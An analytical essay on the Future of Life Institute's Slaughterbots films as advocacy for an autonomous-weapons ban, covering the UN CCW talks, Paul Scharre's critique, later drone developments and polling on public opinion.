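# Film and Fiction as AI Policy Advocacy: Slaughterbots and the Future of Life Institute's Worldbuilding Contest

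## The Slaughterbots films and the UN talks they were made for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that has campaigned since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all from AI. It makes grants, runs public education and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. It has also paid for fiction, alongside its open letters and pledges. In 2017 it funded *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones murder politicians and students, and in 2021 it released a sequel. In 2022 it held a contest for stories about futures in which advanced AI has gone well.

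The films had a narrower purpose than the contest. FLI released each one when governments were meeting, or about to meet, in Geneva to discuss whether to restrict autonomous weapons. The idea for the first film came from Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who had been trying for some years to persuade those governments by ordinary means.

### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

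An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In his 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell compares it to a chess program. People write and start the program, but it then picks the moves, soon in positions that nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon needs no more independence than that. It chooses a target based on what its camera picks up after launch, which the person who launched it does not know. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon because a person steers it and decides when to fire.

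Governments have used the word "autonomous" in different ways. British policy reserved it for machines capable of grasping "higher-level intent". Russell told a parliamentary committee that Britain's promise never to build autonomous weapons therefore ruled out only "weapons that may never exist" (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). States did not agree on even the basic elements of a definition until September 2026 (Italian Foreign Ministry, 2026). They agreed on these elements with a possible future instrument in mind, so there is still no single legal definition.

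These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty covering weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty had 128 states parties in 2026. Its members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

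The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any state party can block a decision even if all the others support it. Russell said in an interview, Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, that governments can therefore make only very weak agreements unless nearly everyone already agrees. In his 2022 essay, he named the United States and Russia as the states preventing any discussion of a legally binding treaty or protocol.

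Most of the pressure for such an instrument came from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations formed in April 2013. Human Rights Watch, which investigates wartime atrocities, wrote to Russell that February asking him to support it. The organization argued at the time that a robot might fail to tell a soldier from a civilian, and might shoot a child holding a toy gun. Russell told Zeta Alpha that this argument was "sort of an insult" to an AI researcher, because engineers could probably solve the recognition problem.

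Russell wrote back to Human Rights Watch that he disagreed with its arguments but thought the weapons should be banned anyway. His own reason came from a trip to China, where he had bought his children radio-controlled quadcopters, an inch across and about $2.50 each, and begun to imagine a weapon of that size. If nobody has to find the target or fly the machine to it, one person can launch a very large number at once.

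He put this case to the CCW in 2015. He told the delegates that a lethal quadcopter could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and that three grams of explosive would be enough to kill at close range. In his speculative scenario, an ordinary shipping container would hold a million of them. He meant this as an appeal to national self-interest, since he doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrust one another's morals. He recalled that the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted with him, unlike the Americans and British.

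That July, Russell and the Australian AI professor Toby Walsh announced an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that FLI had helped to organize it. The letter, FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), predicts that if any major military power pushes ahead with such weapons, an arms race will be close to inevitable. The weapons need no rare materials, so they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. The letter closes with a call for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It has 34,378 signatures, 4,667 of them from AI researchers by Russell's count.

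### From a one-page treatment to a finished film

Nearly everything in *Slaughterbots* is already in that letter, including the armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet preset criteria. Russell made a film because the words were not getting through. Three weeks after the premiere, he told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that experts were failing to convey the risk to the public, the press, soldiers and diplomats. As an example, he described meeting a very senior US Defense Department official, who assured him "with a straight face" that, according to the department's experts, there was no danger of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer system of the *Terminator* films.

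No one on Russell's side had been worried about Skynet. He concluded that if a man in that position had misunderstood so badly, probably everyone else had too. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one conversation, which we know only from Russell's account. His second reason was that journalists kept illustrating the subject with Terminator robots, as anyone could check in a newspaper, and this encouraged readers to think of it as science fiction. A film could replace that image with a different one.

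Russell wrote a one-page treatment, then happened to meet people from Space Digital, a British film and effects company that could produce it. They developed the idea into a script that went through several versions and kept little of his page. The film's most memorable device, a chief executive presenting the weapon on stage as though it were a new phone, "came entirely from the production company", he told Crowder. FLI provided money only after the script had more or less settled, so it backed an existing project rather than commissioning one.

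The title was a compromise. The team had been saying "drones", but American officials object to campaigners using that word for autonomous weapons because they do not want their remotely piloted aircraft drawn into treaty talks. "Slaughterbots" was one of ten or fifteen candidates, and Russell thought it came from the production team. Artists generated all the film's drones by computer, including the one that sits in the chief executive's palm.

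### The film, scene by scene

The film runs for 7 minutes and 47 seconds and has two storylines, the first of which opens the film with a sales pitch. The head of an invented company, StratoEnergetics, shows an audience a drone that fits in his hand, dodges when someone tries to catch it and carries a camera, face recognition and a small shaped charge. He sends it at a mannequin. It dives with a crack like a gunshot and, according to Longreads, leaves a small hole in the forehead. The audience claps. He points out that people already have these cameras and face recognition on their phones. The scene suits Russell's purposes because it replaces the idea of Skynet with a machine that has no mind or malice and is made entirely of familiar parts.

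Next the executive plays footage of the drones killing people. In lines Vice quoted, he says, "Let's watch what happens when the weapons make the decisions," and then, "Now trust me, these are all bad guys." The audience has only his word that the targets are bad. The drone attacks whoever matches the description it has received and cannot check whether that description is fair.

He then claims that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city, and that nuclear weapons are obsolete. The customer has little to do. "Just characterize him, release the swarm, and rest easy," he says, as quoted in The Drive's *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones*. His pitch rests on Russell's central argument. With piloted weapons, an attacker who wants ten thousand drones in the air needs roughly ten thousand pilots, and almost no one except a state can recruit, train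 and command that many people. Without pilots, the only remaining limit is how many drones the attacker can afford.

Russell compared this with Google, which can serve a billion customers without employing a billion people because its software runs in a loop. He told Crowder that anyone who hands the decision to kill to a machine "can have as much death as you want". He and FLI therefore call such devices scalable weapons of mass destruction. He later guessed that one might cost as little as a landmine, about $6. At that price, the executive's $25 million would buy about four million of them.

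The second storyline is a series of atrocities for which nobody claims responsibility. Drones break through windows into the US Senate and, as Lawfare described the scene, kill senators on only one side of the aisle. The scene illustrates that a swarm can select its victims by party, whereas a nuclear bomb kills everyone within range. Russell has said that a swarm could equally select them by sex, age or ethnicity. The scene gives less support to the argument about scale. Russell thinks an attack with a few dozen drones would not need autonomy, since human pilots would be more effective.

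The film returns to the theme of scale with attacks on students at universities in several countries. The Guardian's *'Machines set loose to slaughter'* (2020) describes two men beside a white van in a field who open the back doors and flip a switch, releasing a swarm of drones. Seconds later the swarm enters a classroom full of screaming students through the windows and vents. The men hold remote controls, but they are plainly not flying the drones. Two people with a van have done what would once have taken a military unit, and because the weapons are cheap, anyone could do the same.

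The drama stops there and Russell appears as himself for about forty seconds. He tells viewers that the film is "more than just speculation", because it shows what happens when engineers combine and shrink technologies that already exist. He says that AI could do humanity enormous good, "even in defense", but that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom, and that the time to prevent it is running out. Critics soon attacked both the scenario and the claim that the technology was so close.

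Russell presented the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, at an event the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted during the CCW meeting (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). The Group of Governmental Experts opened its first session the same day, with more than 70 countries taking part.

### What Russell wanted banned

Russell opposed weapons that decide by themselves to kill a human being. He complained to Crowder that people thought he opposed all military AI, or even AI itself. He had no objection to software that analyses intelligence, plans logistics or helps with strategy, or to antimissile systems, which fire without human approval but target missiles, not people. His proposal also did not cover remotely piloted drones. He did not oppose defence research in general, and he has said more than once that scientists owe some help to the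 people willing to die protecting them.

Russell cited the Chemical Weapons Convention to answer the common objection that only law-abiding countries would obey a ban. He told Crowder that chemical weapons are low technology and that anyone can find recipes on the web, yet nobody mass-produces them because of the convention. When Syria made and used small amounts, he said, other countries "came down" on it hard. Because Syria still used them, the success he describes is limited to keeping large quantities off the market.

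Russell credits much of that success to the duties the convention places on industry. A company that receives an order for 500 tons of a precursor chemical has to find out who the buyer is before shipping it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such arrangements, which he regards as a big weakness. For autonomous weapons, he would put similar duties on the makers of small quadcopters. He told Zeta Alpha that a manufacturer should refuse an order for five million of them from a post office box in Libya.

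This is why he can concede that software will spread regardless of any treaty. The ban he described to the House of Lords committee would apply to physical weapons and their mass production. A terrorist group could still convert hobby drones in a workshop, but at that scale it would gain nothing from autonomy, because piloting them by hand would work better. It could not secretly run a factory that made millions. If, as he argues, these weapons are so dangerous because of their numbers, a treaty that only limits numbers is still worth having.

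The comparison with chemical weapons is weakest on inspection. A chemist can test what is in a drum, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their code. The committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, asked Russell how an inspector could tell them apart. Russell proposed regulating piloted weapons as well, by requiring a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit so that no software update could make them autonomous. That might work, but it would mean asking armed forces to accept design rules for weapons that nobody proposes to ban.

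In 2017 he put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even, and he could imagine settling for a partial ban that covered antipersonnel weapons but not submarines or aerial combat. In late 2019 Tegmark brought supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons together at his house in Boston. The group discussed a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out the small drones of the film but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles below 400 grams. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell judged that such a deal would be better than nothing, but he worried that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing at the size limit.

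### The 2021 sequel

FLI released *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* on 30 November 2021, shortly before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. The same production company, by then called Space Film & VFX, made it. Its managing director, Matthew Nelson, said in Prolific North's *Space Film & VFX releases sequel to viral film Slaughterbots* that his team developed the script, filmed in Hungary, Dubai and the UK and finished the effects in seven weeks.

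The first film warned about future weapons, while the sequel assumes they already exist. It shows hypothetical attacks on civilians in a world where autonomous weapons are the preferred tool of armies and of any other group that wants to kill a particular person or community, or a whole population. FLI justified the change in its press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), by stating that slaughterbots had already been used on the battlefield.

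Russell's example of such use is the Kargu, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate. According to a 2021 UN report, Kargus had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya the year before. Turkey's ambassador later told the CCW that the Kargu had never been autonomous. Russell replied that he had kept copies of the original advertisements, in which the manufacturer offered autonomous hits on human targets. The advertisements are good evidence of what the manufacturer was selling in 2017, but they don't establish whether anyone used that mode in Libya.

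FLI had also changed what it asked of governments. In 2017 Russell closed with a general plea against letting machines choose to kill, and the open letter behind it had called for a ban on "offensive" weapons beyond meaningful human control. Diplomats could argue for years over what "offensive" and "meaningful human control" meant. In 2021 FLI adopted the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, a neutral organization with a leading role in developing the laws of war. The Red Cross had recommended a new treaty with binding rules, in particular a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

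That request is narrower than the letter's, since an autonomous submarine that hunts other submarines would presumably escape the prohibition. It also fits Russell's argument better. Submarines are expensive and no one will buy millions of them, as he told Zeta Alpha, but an attacker could multiply small antipersonnel drones without limit. The request also came from an organization that governments already consult on the laws of war, which gave it an authority that a group of AI researchers could not. Jones (2021) wrote in the institute's *Special Newsletter* that FLI directed viewers to an Amnesty International petition supporting the treaty and arranged a panel discussion in which Maya Brehm of the Red Cross set out the recommendation alongside Russell, Tegmark and Richard Moyes of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

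## The dispute over whether the film was realistic or alarmist

The film's best-known critic is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He later joined the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for banning autonomous weapons.

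Russell and FLI's Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn replied in the same magazine in January 2018, and Scharre answered them in February. Neither side disputed that engineers could build the drone. Scharre objected to the film's scenario, which he thought depended on four assumptions, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018): that governments will mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there will be no effective defence, that governments will fail to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists will be capable of large coordinated attacks. He said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

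### Would governments mass-produce them?

According to Turchin's summary in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Russell and his co-authors replied that states may well have an incentive to build large drone armies. States were certainly interested. In *Spiel mir den Code vom Tod*, an article in the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat, Belser and Kipfer (2021) describe a 2016 test in which three US Navy jets released 103 small drones that organized themselves and flew in formation.

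However, an army may want swarms without wanting to kill half a city with them. Scharre's first assumption is about purpose as well as production, since it is that governments build the drones "to use them as weapons of mass destruction".

Russell's argument about scale requires only that the drones be mass-produced. A government could order a million of them to fight another army, and the same stockpile could be used to kill civilians. Even if Scharre is right about what governments intend, that would not by itself answer Russell's argument.

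### Could anyone stop them?

Scharre was most scornful of the film's treatment of defence. "Every military technology has a countermeasure," he wrote, and the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones. He thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls for the others, but his answer was to have several layers of defence.

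Russell and his co-authors replied that defending against small drones is hard. Turchin, who agrees with them, adds that good protection is possible only for a small group of people and for a short time. That seems right for the attack on the students. A base commander can put netting and jammers around a hangar, but a university has hundreds of windows and thousands of people walking between buildings, and would have to keep its defences up every day against an attack that might never come. A contributor to Lawfare also sided with the film, writing that our ability to defend ourselves is limited and that we should plan for malicious swarms "in civilian environments".

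Scharre's argument about countermeasures is a good answer to the fictional executive's boast that nobody can stop his product. It is less reassuring about the people in the classroom, because a countermeasure only helps where someone has paid for it and installed it.

### Could terrorists get them and use them?

Russell and his co-authors argued that terrorists could obtain many drones and use them in a coordinated attack. FLI's 2015 open letter had already predicted a black market in autonomous weapons. Their case is stronger on coordination than on supply. A large attack normally takes many trained people who can keep a secret. Autonomy would remove the need for most of them, but the group would still have to buy the weapons, store them and move them into position unnoticed.

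While the two sides were writing, somebody attacked a Russian air base in Syria with homemade drones. Scharre put the number of drones at 13. Turchin put it at 31, at about $200 each, and estimated the damage in the millions of dollars. Turchin took the attack as a sign of how real the danger was. Scharre also took it seriously, and in his last contribution, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he predicted more such attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy, and eventually with drones that cooperate as a swarm. But he doubted that non-state groups would ever reach a scale that deserved the name "weapons of mass destruction".

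Both of these assumptions are about terrorists, but the film never identifies the killers. Belser and Kipfer point out that the murdered students had all shared a video about political corruption. A government or a political faction has the most obvious motive for killing them. Neither would need to steal the weapons or overcome the problems of organizing in secret, so half of Scharre's list would not apply.

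In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre said that security forces have sometimes refused a dictator's order to fire on their own people, as some did when the Eastern Bloc fell. Autonomous weapons could remove that check, a concern he called "very, very valid". It is odd that neither the film nor its best-known critic made more of this scenario, since it requires the fewest assumptions.

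### What still divided them

In his final article, Scharre wrote that people can agree on what is technically feasible and still disagree strongly about how a technology will play out. He thought these disagreements were as much about politics and "how human institutions react to technology" as about engineering. He expected governments to guard their weapons and develop defences, while Russell expected cheap weapons to spread faster than governments could respond.

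Scharre did have concerns about autonomous weapons in general. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that covers global risks, he worried about a "flash war", in which machines on both sides escalate faster than people can intervene. He compared it to the sudden stock market crashes that automated trading has caused. This danger comes from how fast opposing militaries' systems react to each other, so it would exist even if terrorists never obtained drones.

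### Would a ban have covered the weapons in the film?

Scharre also argued that a treaty would be the wrong remedy even if the danger were real. He doubted that a ban would cover the drones in the film, because they are "fairly discriminate". Each one kills its target and spares the person in the next seat, so the drones fit poorly with the CCW's concern with indiscriminate weapons. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, and Scharre explained on the FLI podcast that some governments therefore see no value in a new treaty that bans them again.

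Whether a ban would cover the film's drones depends on its wording. The position FLI adopted in 2021 would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, however precise they are, and would plainly cover the drones. The 2015 letter's reference to "offensive" weapons left much more room for doubt. Scharre had found a gap in what FLI was asking for in 2017, but better drafting could close it.

His other objection was that no treaty can stop improvised weapons. He compared them to the cars that terrorists drive into crowds, and wrote that the technology for making crude autonomous weapons out of hobby drones was "already too ubiquitous to stop". Russell concedes nearly all of this, since the treaty he wants would limit only mass production.

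To defeat the case for such a treaty, Scharre would have to show that governments won't mass-produce the weapons even without one, or that they would do so despite one. Russell and his co-authors called Scharre's claim that a ban would be ineffective "inconsistent with the historical record". Their best precedent is the ban on chemical weapons.

On the podcast, Scharre also described a case for a ban that doesn't depend on the threat of massacre by swarm. The law allowed armies to use landmines if they marked and recorded their minefields, but many scattered mines from the air instead. Campaigners concluded that armies could not be trusted with mines, even if careful use was possible in theory. Some people say the same about autonomous weapons. Scharre didn't adopt that argument, but he called it "pretty reasonable and defensible", a much more favorable judgment than he gave the film.

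### Other verdicts at the time

Several commentators objected to the film's tone. CNN (2017) described it as a "sensationalistic turn" in a campaign that had previously relied on open letters and academic language. The campaigners, whose 2015 letter had warned of "armed quadcopters", were now warning of "slaughterbots". But CNN also said that such atrocities, though not yet possible, would become possible as the technology developed.

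Tom Callender was more hostile. In *Why the Effort to Ban 'Killer Robots' in Warfare Is Misguided* (2017), he complained of a "multimedia shock campaign" that included a website for the fictional arms company. Academics also disagreed. In *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?*, a debate on The Conversation, one contributor worried that "over-dramatic films" might cause panic and distress when the subject needed calm discussion. The other, Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University, who belonged to a group campaigning for controls on robot weapons, welcomed the film as a wake-up call.

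A film can be sensational and still be right about the danger. The charge of alarmism is fairest when applied to Russell's remarks after the drama. He calls the film "more than just speculation", which is true of the components but much less certain of the massacres, and viewers cannot tell which he means.

In *Military robots are getting smaller and more capable* (2017), The Economist examined the engineering by looking at a US Army research programme on miniature robots that was ending after ten years. Palm-sized spy drones were science fiction when the programme began and commonplace by 2017. Swarming had advanced much less. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had flown drones in impressive formations, but only with the help of sensors on the ground and a central controller. In a demonstration that August, three robots kept formation using only their own equipment.

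The next Army programme was meant to close that gap, probably by 2022. The Economist thought the film might then "seem a lot less fictional". But it was less hopeful than Russell that a treaty could prevent such weapons. It predicted that if small robots could be made to work together without human control, "someone, somewhere will do it".

In April 2018 the Swiss government's drone and robotics centre tested whether an explosive as small as the one Russell had described could kill. Its staff set off a charge of that size against a model of a human head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving. They published the result under a headline that began "Fake news?". The test rebutted the idea that the device was a cinematic trick, but Scharre had never claimed that. His doubts were about governments and terrorists, which the test did not examine.

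Turchin reports a different complaint from some people who worry about advanced AI, who thought the film distracted from the larger danger of AI systems that improve themselves without limit. Turchin concluded that drone swarms alone were unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilization in a new world war.

### Had slaughterbots already been used?

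FLI's 2021 claim that slaughterbots had already been used in battle rested mainly on the UN report about Kargu drones in Libya. Belser and Kipfer found the report's passage on the drones brief and rather vague, although they wrote that the 2017 film's dystopia seemed to have come true for the first time.

The manufacturer's reply is more revealing than the Turkish ambassador's flat denial. According to Belser and Kipfer, its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that the drones find targets by themselves but a human can abort the mission at any time. This leaves open whether the drones are autonomous weapons. They are if they attack unless somebody intervenes, because they then need no further human action, but not if they wait for approval.

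It is still uncertain what the drones did in Libya. Swissinfo's *Switzerland's lead in AI drone technology raises ethical questions* (2023) reported only that they "may have" attacked without human control, and Longreads noted that it is difficult to prove that no human was involved somewhere. FLI presented a plausible but unproven claim as fact. The name "slaughterbots" made the claim even stronger, because to someone who had seen the first film it meant palm-sized drones murdering large numbers of civilians. The UN report did not describe anything like that.

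### The record to late 2026

The war in Ukraine has been the largest test of small drones so far. Ukraine builds or modifies, then deploys, around a million a year, according to an estimate reported by Swissinfo. This is the clearest point in Russell's favour, since it shows a government can field cheap flying weapons in enormous numbers when it has a reason to. It does not show governments building them for massacres, which was the part Scharre doubted.

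Most of the change has been in how much the drones do for themselves. Longreads reported that autonomous drones in Ukraine could target people, but that for the moment a human directed them to do so. Jamming pushes armies towards more autonomy, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot is useless unless it can complete its mission alone. *Operation scenarios*, by the Swiss army's Taskforce Drones, lists an "autonomous final approach" as one way for an attack drone to cope with interference after people have found the target. Jamming, one of the countermeasures Scharre had counted on, stops many piloted drones but also gives armies a reason to build the kind of weapon Russell feared.

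The technology that lets one person control several drones has also advanced. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* reported that a single operator had struck three targets at the same time. The company, Auterion, also said it had shipped more than 30,000 of its strike kits to Ukraine. Three targets is far fewer than the thousands in the film, but it is becoming less necessary to have one pilot for each drone.

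The kits are a problem for Russell's treaty, because armies now have a lawful reason to buy piloted drones by the hundred thousand. If they can add autonomy later, a limit on factories achieves little without the physical safeguard he proposed for piloted drones.

Defences have improved, as Scharre said they would, but are still far from complete. In UNITED24 Media's *US Microwave Weapon Just Defeated Fiber-Optic Drones for the First Time*, the American company Epirus reported that its microwave weapon had disabled a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, a type that ordinary jamming cannot stop. But armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, was still running trials to close a "capability gap" in protection against minidrones, with a purchase planned under the 2027 army budget. If the army of a rich country at peace still has that gap, its schools and universities certainly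 do too, so Scharre's remark about chicken wire now looks too confident.

Longreads, citing an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an Israeli data system called Lavender that reportedly chose human targets in Gaza from patterns in their behaviour, with "little human oversight". This resembles the film's selection of victims by their data, but Lavender is not itself a weapon, and people still had to carry out the attacks.

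By late 2026, no attack like those in the film, in which autonomous swarms massacre civilians and nobody knows who sent them, had been publicly reported. Scharre's forecast that non-state groups would not reach that scale has therefore held for almost nine years. This cannot be due to a treaty, because states have not concluded one. Russell never gave a date for his scenario, so the lack of attacks does not refute him, but it is evidence against the film's warning that time was running out. Even *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a forum essay arguing that most of the necessary technology already exists, treats miniature autonomous weapons as a "looming arrival".

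## What the films changed at the UN and in public opinion

The lack of a treaty does not by itself mean that *Slaughterbots* failed. The film may have drawn attention to autonomous weapons, turned people against them, or helped win over governments that a few others then blocked. The evidence that it drew attention is fairly good. The evidence for the other two effects is largely events that followed the film's release and have other explanations.

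### How many people watched

By 5 December 2017, three weeks after the premiere, the film had "hundreds of thousands of hits on YouTube", according to Crowder. Four years later, FLI put the total at over 70 million in its press release for the sequel, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021). The two figures are hard to compare because the first covers only YouTube and FLI did not explain what it counted. One person can watch several times, and some viewers stop after a few seconds, so probably well under 70 million people watched to the end.

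Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), also reported "a vast amount of media coverage" in *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017). It mentioned The Guardian and discussions at the Center for New American Security, which is Scharre's think tank, so at least some of the attention was hostile. In April 2024, Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?* still introduced Russell as someone who had helped to make a "viral 2017 video". Even the lowest of these figures is an unusually large audience for a short film about arms control.

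### Why the polls do not show an effect

In late 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned a survey from Ipsos, a market research company. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) reports that 61% of 18,795 adults opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. The figure had been 56% in January 2017, ten months before the film. Ipsos repeated the question two years later for its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

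| Survey | Countries | Oppose | Support | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The five-point rise after the film's release may have had other causes. The averages cover different sets of countries (Human Rights Watch, 2019), so some of the rise may come from the countries that Ipsos added. Nearly two years also passed between the first two surveys, during which the campaign was busy and the subject was often in the news. Ipsos published no question about whether people had seen the film, so there is no way to compare viewers with everyone else.

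The results for single countries make the film an even less likely cause, because opinion appears to have moved in opposite directions in the United States and Russia. In the United States, support for using the weapons fell to 24% in 2018, from 34% in the earlier poll, which Ipsos reported in *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. In Russia, opposition fell from 69% to 59%. Ipsos treats a national result as accurate to within 3.5 or 5 points, depending on the sample, so some of these changes may be noise.

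Seventy million people would be less than 1% of the world's population, and the film had presumably reached fewer than that by 2018. It could hardly have shifted an international average by five points unless it also affected people who had only heard about it. Opposition also did not change between the second and third surveys, while the film was still gaining views.

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers of 1,000 Americans surveyed in 2018 with those of another 1,000 asked the same questions in 2020. Opposition to military uses of AI rose slightly. Both surveys took place after *Slaughterbots* was released, so they provide no baseline from before the film.

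A much earlier survey provides such a baseline. In May 2013, a month after the campaign began, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) reported the results more than four years before *Slaughterbots* came out. If most people already opposed the weapons, the film had fewer minds to change than its makers may have supposed.

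### Experiments with "killer robots" and science fiction

The 2013 survey also tested the campaign's language. Some respondents read about "stopping killer robots" and others about "banning fully autonomous weapons", but the wording made no significant difference to their views. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who reported the result, concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". Carpenter added that the phrase "killer robots" did seem to affect how the media covered the campaign. That fits the case of *Slaughterbots*, which has a title in the same style and had its clearest success with the press.

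Carpenter and Kevin Young later studied science fiction itself in a 2018 paper in International Studies Quarterly, which they summarized for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered it afterwards. If being reminded of such films frightens people, those asked about the films first should have been more hostile to the weapons.

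In the sample as a whole, asking about films first did not increase opposition to the weapons. Calling them "killer robots" again made no difference. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed than others, and more strongly so if the questions about films came first, but this held only for the most devoted fans.

The experiment is a good reason to doubt that campaigners scared the public into its opinions, as critics of the film's tone suspected. It is weaker evidence about *Slaughterbots* itself, because being asked about a Terminator film is much milder than watching students die in a classroom, and *Slaughterbots*, unlike Hollywood films, ends with a professor asking for a treaty. Measuring the film's effect would require showing it to a randomly chosen group, showing another group something else, and questioning both again weeks later.

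### The precedent of *The Day After*

Researchers did try to measure the effect of an earlier film about a weapon, *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri that the American network ABC broadcast in November 1983. David Craig, a television producer who teaches at the University of Southern California, told GBH (2023) that the film, as fiction, could reach more people than news programmes about the arms race did. The subtitle of his book on the film includes the claim that it "Helped End the Cold War".

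Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) report in *Before and after the day after* that more than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*. They ran national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast, and also checked whether people had contacted the White House, Congress, ABC or antinuclear groups. Views on defence and nuclear war changed little, and no new movement appeared. The one surprise was that support for President Reagan rose, although the film's admirers had expected it to damage his nuclear policy.

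This was the usual result. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, written for a symposium on nuclear war, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed the research on the film and listed more than a dozen studies that found no effect on what people wanted their government to do about nuclear weapons. Some studies surveyed national samples and others surveyed students, from minutes to months after the broadcast. Viewers did think about nuclear war more often, pictured its aftermath more bleakly and in some cases worried more. The extra thinking faded after several weeks. It also occurred in people who had not watched, which suggests that the publicity around the film mattered more than the film.

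Fiske's explanation was that people take their political preferences from their social groups, lifelong values and major historical events, and that the media mostly make them think harder about what they already believe. She also pointed out that *The Day After* did not discuss nuclear policy or whether political action could make a difference.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought the polls on government policy had given too narrow a picture. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People felt less able to do anything to prevent a nuclear war, but they were more likely to say they intended to try, especially if they had seen the film. Fiske had found no effect on people's sense that they could make a difference, so the evidence conflicts. That sense matters because, in her review, activists differed from other people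 mainly in thinking often about nuclear war and believing they could help prevent it. A frightening film may make people think about nuclear war more often but weaken their belief that they can help prevent it. FLI's second film at least gave viewers something to do, since it came with a specific proposal and a petition to sign.

The comparison between *Slaughterbots* and *The Day After* has limits. When *The Day After* aired, about 77% of Americans already favoured a mutual nuclear freeze, so support had little room to grow. Americans had also been hearing about nuclear war for nearly forty years, whereas drone swarms were new to most people in 2017. Opinions on a new subject are probably easier to change, so *Slaughterbots* may have changed each viewer's opinion more than *The Day After* did. But it reached a much smaller share of any country's population, and its viewers did not all have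 to watch on the same night.

The best case for the influence of *The Day After* is its effect on Ronald Reagan, who saw it at a private screening in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". The campaign group World BEYOND War recounts this in *After the Day After* and adds that the film changed his mind about nuclear policy, which is harder to establish than his mood. Still, a film shown to diplomats in Geneva might work in the same way, by affecting a few powerful people without changing public opinion much.

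### Opinion in 2026

The largest recent survey suggests that people object to autonomous killing but not to military AI in general. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system received the lowest rating in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

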